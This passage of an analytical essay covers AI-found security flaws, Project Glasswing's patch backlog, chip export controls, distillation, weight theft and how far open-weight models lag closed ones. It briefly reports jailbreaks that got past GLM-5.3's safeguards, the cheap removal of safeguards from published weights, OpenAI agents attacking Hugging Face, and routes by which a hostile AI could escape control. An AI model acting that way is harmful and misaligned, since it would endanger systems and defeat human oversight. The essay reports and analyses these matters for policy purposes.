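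Air filters protect against viruses without helping anyone make one, but many AI capabilities are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds security holes helps whoever uses it first. Still, some uses favour defence. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's Claude looked for ways to shrink the attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach) of 25 open-source programs. When developers remove an unneeded feature, attackers can no longer exploit its flaws, including those nobody has discovered. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this "the one thing that reliably works".

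### Early access for defenders

AI companies have started to use the buffer for cybersecurity by giving defenders their strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. By early June those organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). In August Anthropic let more customers have Mythos 5 scan their code, though they receive only its findings and can't use the model directly. *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (The Next Web, 2026), which reported the change, also mentions $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and sorted defenders into three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating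 Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI has a tool called Aardvark for automating security work, and Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and repair flaws (TechInformed, *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*).

Well-staffed organisations have benefited from this access. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had shipped over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before Glasswing, an older Claude model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Kapoor and Narayanan call such schemes "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government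 agencies lack the staff to benefit in the same way.

### How quickly people repair what AI finds

Open-source software is a harder test, because volunteers maintain much of it and nearly everyone depends on it. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks what happens to the flaws its models find there. By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects.

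A week later Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published a scathing review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He worked from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 of the findings. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. The ledger marks 217 of them as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. Only 15 of the 217 fixes had appeared since early September.

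The figure of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the review, notes that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws with a published patch, only 217 of which are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Several hundred of the 4,866 therefore probably have patches already. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the growing number of duplicates doesn't show, as Garrity also argued, that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, as KIberblick points out, so it has an interest in this argument too.

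The dashboard's own figures are still worrying. A message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list preserves the totals from May.

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched | Still without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in a little over five months, while the number without one tripled. On average, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week and received about 149 new reports. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. The comparison is rough, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic stopped counting some duplicates in November. But it suggests that a short delay can achieve little here, since maintainers would have patched only about 60 of these flaws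 in the 18 days that the government kept Fable 5 offline.

Human work is the slow part of handling the vulnerabilities that AI finds. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and it began sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. That moves the checking to people who have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the first 34 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and he had yet to assess the other nine. Walton (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, on the "seemingly unending deluge" of such reports. Stanley added that maintainers now use AI to write fixes, which may raise the pace. KIberblick runs a much smaller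 scanning project that checks every finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the issues in 80% of its 120 reports.

A patch protects only the people who install it. In October Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, patching could take up most of the time before they catch up. Companies are also adding new software with new flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers found dozens of flaws in programs that connect AI assistants to other computer systems, and that many still had no fix in late November.

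The buffer may be less wasted than this evidence suggests. The dashboard leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, and those repairs may be most of the benefit. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he could credit to Anthropic. That is only partly reassuring, because most unpatched flaws are still secret, and secrecy protects them only until someone else's model finds them.

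### Attacks that cost less than the defence

Adaptation may fail if an attack is much cheaper than the defence against it. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. One patch can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost, which partly offsets this disadvantage in software. But against a biological virus, every person needs a vaccine or mask, and a group that can make one new virus may be able to make another.

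Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can restrict those whether or not the attacker uses AI. They are right about the kind of defence but say less about how much of it is needed. If AI gives many more people the knowledge, there will be many more attempts to get past the checks on DNA orders, and a check that stops 99 out of 100 may no longer be enough. Buterin favours defences that work against almost any virus, such as clean indoor air, so that defenders don't have to respond to each attack separately. These could work well, but few buildings have them yet.

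There may also be too little time to prepare. Toner writes that if AI brings several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of his own views and proposed two responses. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks, to give them a strong reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, and no signature could authorise one machine without authorising them all. He regards both measures as stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

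An uncontrolled superintelligence is the hardest case to prepare for. Toner says her argument does not cover it, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Buterin thinks that a hostile AI would have to hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people, and that defences against human attackers would block those routes too. Those defences might well stop a system only somewhat better than its opponents, and tighter security would have hindered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They could fail against a system that finds new holes faster than anyone can patch them, and the open-source backlog suggests that a system may not need to be superintelligent to do that.

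Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative and expect people to keep control of important decisions. They think some resilience measures help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders. Publishing open models also builds resilience if AI remains a normal technology, but they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, although nobody can take back models published in the meantime. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects their premise but argues that their policies may still be right, because such an unusual technology makes it even more important not to slow down defences.

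### Common ground with nonproliferation

Supporters of adaptation want many of the same delays as supporters of restriction. Toner approves of companies keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent, and she thinks chip export controls can help limit who can train frontier models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard export controls as a modest measure.

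Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation privately want much the same thing she does. When she presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists. She thinks they should say so openly, because people who hear them argue for stopping terrorists indefinitely will reasonably expect permanent and increasingly intrusive controls.

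The two sides disagree again when a delay ends. When a dangerous capability gets cheaper, a supporter of strict nonproliferation has a reason to extend the controls to smaller developers and smaller computers. Toner would let the controls lapse and rely on the defences built in the meantime. If the defences aren't ready, she must either let the capability spread anyway or ask for more time, with no guarantee that anyone will use the extra months better than the first ones.

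## What determines who controls frontier systems

How long a dangerous capability stays limited to a few actors depends on what others need to get it. A company building its own frontier model needs chips, money, data centres and skilled researchers. It needs less of each if it trains on a stronger model's answers, and very little if somebody steals or publishes that model's weights. American policy has concentrated on chips, which officials can count and seize.

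### Chips and export controls

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A few governments can therefore control the supply by regulating a few companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but relaxed the rules in January 2026.

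The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, used to presume that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), it now decides case by case. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. According to the law firm Covington (2026), a 25% tariff will presumably apply to chips made abroad when they enter the United States for testing. The rule also caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips of this class. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

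China's government also influences whether Chinese developers get American chips. On the day of the new rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks thought China was "rejecting" the H200. Some months later, Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reported that the US had granted licences but no chips had been delivered, because Beijing had banned companies from deploying them. Nvidia was forecasting no revenue from China for the quarter. If Blockport's account is right, Beijing would rather build up its own chip industry than ease its developers' shortage, which is evidence against the assumption that China will take every chip it can get.

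Chips also reach China without licences. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. The number is very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of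 140,000.

A Chinese company can also leave the chips abroad and use them there. Senators asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In May, BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere. Quartz (2026) reported concern that some subsidiaries had acquired Blackwell chips through places such as Malaysia. A company that only rents computing time from a foreign data centre doesn't import any chips. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

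### Money and data centres

Developers seldom publish what a frontier training run costs, but anyone can make a rough estimate. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token (TechBriefly, 2026). Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares that run with runs of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The American export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about twice the size of the largest runs at the time. The table assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed, rents for $2 an hour and costs about $31,000 to buy.

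| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Cost of renting them | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 | $10 million | $60 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $140 million | $900 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | $1.4 billion | $9 billion |

The table covers only one successful run. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model excludes earlier research and experiments. A developer also pays for staff, failed runs, later stages of training and enough computers to serve its customers.

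The difference between the rows still matters for policy. Thousands of companies could find $10 million, and a smuggler could plausibly supply 2,000 chips. Only the largest technology companies, well-funded AI developers and rich states can spend billions on one model, and 290,000 chips in one place need an electricity supply that is hard to hide. The median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would be enough for nearly five simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, but only if the smugglers delivered them to the same few buyers, who could wire them together. The 900,000 chips that the January rule might allow would be enough for three runs of 10^27 FLOP.

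Investors and cloud companies decide who can attempt a frontier training run, but governments can override their decisions by funding developers themselves. The House committees that investigated Chinese AI in 2026 found that state investment funds and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses.

A developer can also avoid most of the cost by starting from an existing model. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. Because the base model was already free to download, others with enough skill and compute could have tried the same thing.

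### Theft of weights and research secrets

RAND, an American research organisation, published the usual yardstick for protecting weights against theft in 2024. Its five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. An amateur.
2. A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt.
3. A criminal syndicate or an insider.
4. A leading state's intelligence service in a routine operation.
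5. The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority.

RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth security level without help from national security agencies. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders have to rely on their stated aims. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that the new measures weren't meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That standard is roughly RAND's third level, and it matches the modest aim in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which would accept losing a model to a rival superpower.

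One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, and a closed model of that size would take 42 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second it would take almost six months, which gives a security team far more time to notice. But this limit doesn't stop leaks by people who are allowed to have a copy. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Both leaks support the worry that each additional holder of a model makes its publication more likely.

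Research ideas are harder to protect than weights, because employees carry them to their next job. Employees may also copy documents. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Someone who steals ideas still has to pay for a training run, so chip controls offer some protection after this kind of theft, though much less after a theft of weights.

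### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include worked solutions, the second model can learn methods that the first had to discover through expensive trial and error. The developer needs only an ordinary customer's access, not the original weights. The copy usually learns best what the questions covered, and the developer needs a decent base model to start from.

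In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China states that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using "proxy networks and fraudulent accounts" to harvest answers. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on this harvesting.

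In a 2025 *Nature* article about its R1 model, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation. It said it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added another model's output. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible, since people often post AI-written text online, but it concerns a model from 2024 and doesn't address Anthropic's claim about fraudulent accounts.

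Even if every accusation is true, distillation can explain only part of the catch-up. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, which is a high estimate, they would total 160 billion tokens, or about 0.6% of what Z.ai used to train GLM-5. That is too little to replace the main stage of training, which still needs chips and data. It could matter a great deal in post-training, where a small amount of excellent material changes how well a model writes code or reasons.

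Reinforcement learning could also explain these gains. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai attributed the improvement to more reinforcement learning in artificial practice environments. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above Fable 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. A model that only imitated others would be unlikely to beat them. The comparison with Fable 5 is slightly unfair because Z.ai tested it with the filters that pass some questions to a weaker model, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't have this problem. Nobody outside these companies can properly separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning, because that would require a record of what went into the training.

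American developers can make distillation harder by verifying customers, watching for suspicious patterns and hiding a model's reasoning. Distillers can get around the first two by using resellers and false identities. Stricter measures also annoy honest customers, and developers can't rule out distillation while they sell access to their models' answers.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

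These barriers are irrelevant when a developer publishes its model's weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes several commercial reasons to publish. Publishing draws attention to a start-up, which helps it find investors and staff. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models, and publishing lets others supply the computers to run the current ones.

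American chip controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they also give those developers a reason to publish what they build. A government worried mainly about China's military might accept that tradeoff, but one worried mainly about terrorists and criminals should be much less willing to.

Beijing could stop the publication of model weights, and Webster infers that officials did not consider models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster doesn't read this as a promise to keep publishing weights, as many listeners did, because Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The words about openness also go back to a 2017 government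 plan, which predates modern language models. In Webster's view, Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The export controls on weights that Beijing proposed in October fit that reading better than they fit a firm commitment to openness.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind. The authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely, and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. If so, the Chinese government may act for much the same reason the American government did in June, but only after somebody has used a model that it can no longer recall.

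### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, so that it could test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. On X the company argued that defenders need "an open shield" when so much of what attackers can reach is already open. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

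According to the model card, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise, so the surprise seems to have been how far the skill extended. The model improved most at exploiting flaws after finding them, though KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that it still trailed the best closed models in this area.

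Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This is a strange safety rule, because it covers companies that have large security teams and reputations to protect, but not a criminal running the model on a rented server. It looks more like a way to keep some control over rich competitors.

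On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks released so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in its tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it competes with Z.ai and has argued for years that capable models need safeguards. Even perfect refusals would have been a weak barrier, because stripping the safeguards from the weights would cost a few thousand dollars of compute, according to the House committees.

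*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks, which gave its chosen partners a head start but did very little for everybody else. The delay was still a real change for a company that had published GLM-5.2 three days after opening it to subscribers. It showed that a Chinese developer would accept some disadvantage for the sake of caution without any public order from Beijing. By early December, the model card showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, so it is now too late to extend the delay.

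### The House committees' investigation

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor, and received classified briefings from the government.

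Airbnb and DoorDash have both disclosed details of their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

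The committees' political aim is plain from the subtitle of their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026): "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Both chairmen are Republicans, and their foreword compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Smalley (2026) also puts that comparison near the top of *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

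The comparison is only partly right. A company that has built a model into its products may find it slow and expensive to replace, as DoorDash expects. But Beijing can't switch off a model running on an American server, and the committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of customers' data going to China. Companies would become dependent later, if they needed newer versions and Chinese developers charged for them or stopped publishing them. Z.ai's new licence is a small step in that direction.

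The charge that China planned all this has weaker support. The foreword cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote about binding customers to Chinese technology. These show that some officials and scholars welcome dependence, but not that Z.ai or Moonshot publishes its models to create it. The commercial reasons Webster gives would explain the publishing without any plan. The committees' own second finding is that American companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, and that American developers don't offer a competitive alternative.

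The accusation about distillation is the hardest part to check, since some of the evidence may be in the classified annex. The accusation also suits the chairmen's argument, because progress that rests on theft is a reason to punish China and doesn't count against American chip controls. They recommend penalizing "illicit extraction", building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and sharing information about threats. Most of these measures would be sensible even if Chinese developers had never copied another model's answers.

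### What American law could restrict

American export law controls what leaves the United States or goes to foreigners, but it generally doesn't cover technology that anyone may obtain and pass on. The January 2025 rule exempted published weights on the same principle. Congress or the Commerce Department could remove that exemption for American models, but neither could use export law to stop Z.ai from posting weights in China, because nothing would be leaving the United States.

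In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are chips and computing services, which a developer needs before it has a model to publish. Harvard Law Review considers a wider argument based on distillation, which is that if a customer can copy a model's abilities by querying it, giving the customer access amounts to exporting the technology. But it notes that under the export rules, merely potential access is not a release. The rules also exclude a program's machine-readable code from one definition of an export, and model weights resemble that code more than anything a person could read.

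A rule against publishing the weights of American models would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents concern encryption in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as weapons that needed an export licence. According to an article in Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein won a ruling that he had a right to publish one. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. Two other appeals courts later held that the First Amendment covers source code, but one of them upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

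Weights look easier to regulate than source code because programmers read code to learn how something works, while nobody reads a model's 744 billion weights for ideas. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A different Lawfare article argues that language models are both made of expression and models of it, so courts should treat them as pure speech and demand an extremely strong reason for any restriction. Mark and Scher's view seems closer to the DVD case, but no court has settled the matter.

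Limits on open release could be treated as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, and American courts are deeply suspicious of those. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends designing any licensing system as if weights were speech, whether or not they are. In film censorship cases, courts required officials to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. A licensing rule that covered only models shown in testing to have a dangerous ability, and set a short deadline for decisions, would have a fair chance of being upheld, and a much better one than a ban on publishing any model above a certain size.

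The government has more freedom to regulate what companies do with weights. It can refuse to buy products that contain particular models, and could require companies that host those models to test them for dangerous abilities. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like others, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The Trump administration has considered harsher measures, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions might deter large American companies from using Chinese models. They would directly cost the developers little, since Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing, and they would not deter criminals.

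### Which controls weaken as models get cheaper

Toner's point that any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach applies most clearly to chip controls. If the compute needed to match GLM-5 halved every year, the number of chips required would fall from 2,000 to 250 in three years, and no inspector could track every group of 250 chips. Falling costs also make it harder to license publication, because more developers would have something worth publishing. Chip controls stay effective longer at the frontier and against anyone who wants to run a model on an enormous scale. Protection against theft also stays valuable for the newest models, though it matters less for old ones that others can rebuild or download.

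It is still uncertain whether chip controls decide who leads in AI. TechBriefly reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips, and Blockport reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to train and run on them. Neither is a strong source, but if both are right, a Chinese developer can build a good model without Nvidia. That wouldn't show what the same developer could have built with better chips, so Just Security goes too far in concluding that controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads. The forum analysis of the H200 rule puts Huawei's best available chip at 60% of an H100's performance, and Huawei can't make as many as it would like.

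Comparing the gap in compute with the gap in ability would provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' average lag behind closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. If American developers' advantage in chips keeps growing and the lag does not, chips matter less than Amodei believes. If the lag grows, the reason may be chips or better defences against distillation, and it would help to know which came first. A Chinese model that led the world would refute his view if it had been trained on documented Chinese hardware and without American models' answers.

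The blocked H200 shipments could provide the clearest test of whether a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back. If Beijing lets several hundred thousand of the chips in and the developers catch up over the following year, the shortage was the cause, but if they stay about as far behind as before, something else was holding them back.

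## How far other developers trail the frontier

Estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Companies typically take longer than two months to patch a flaw that attackers are already using, but ten months would give defenders time to do a good deal of work. Much of the variation comes from different tests and different definitions of catching up.

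### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

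By 3 December, the same model was 93 days behind. A lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so it is smallest on release day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

Each of these figures is the age of a closed model when an open model matched it. Nobody can yet know how long open models will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in December.

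Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch measured the lag back to the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It compared the models on its general index, which combines many tests into one scale so that researchers can still compare models after the older tests have become too easy.

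The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so it may have matched Gemini 3 Pro or fallen well short.

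Open models were on average 8 points behind the frontier, which has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so six months seems a better estimate of the lag than four for the first part of 2026.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models lagged closed ones by about three months. The more exact estimate, covering the period since January 2023, was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. At one point in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Because the interval is so wide and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, the rise from three months to four is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind.

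### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines the results with item response theory, a method that examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

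1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the scale in CAISI's charts, a model 400 points better has ten times the odds of success, so it would succeed at the same task about 91% of the time.

CAISI fitted this formula to 15 sets of tests and 35 models. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyberattack tasks, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

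| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
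| Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scores close to the leading models in mathematics and science, where the tests have become too easy to separate them. The differences are much larger in hacking and in the program-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and hasn't published. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's test.

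### Training to the test and unreleased models

A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from the training data. Either raises the model's score more than its usefulness. This may help explain why open models trailed further on private tests than on public ones in a 2026 forum analysis of 17 sets of tests. The analysis measured how long open models took to reach each score a closed model had already reached, usually in steps of five percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

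The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to run Chinese models, and some hosts run the models badly. Several of the "private" tests are also partly exposed to closed developers, which could inflate closed models' scores. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results, so bad hosting can't explain the model's poor result on CAISI's unpublished test.

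The forum analysis found that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. By their account, this time has halved with every era. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2.

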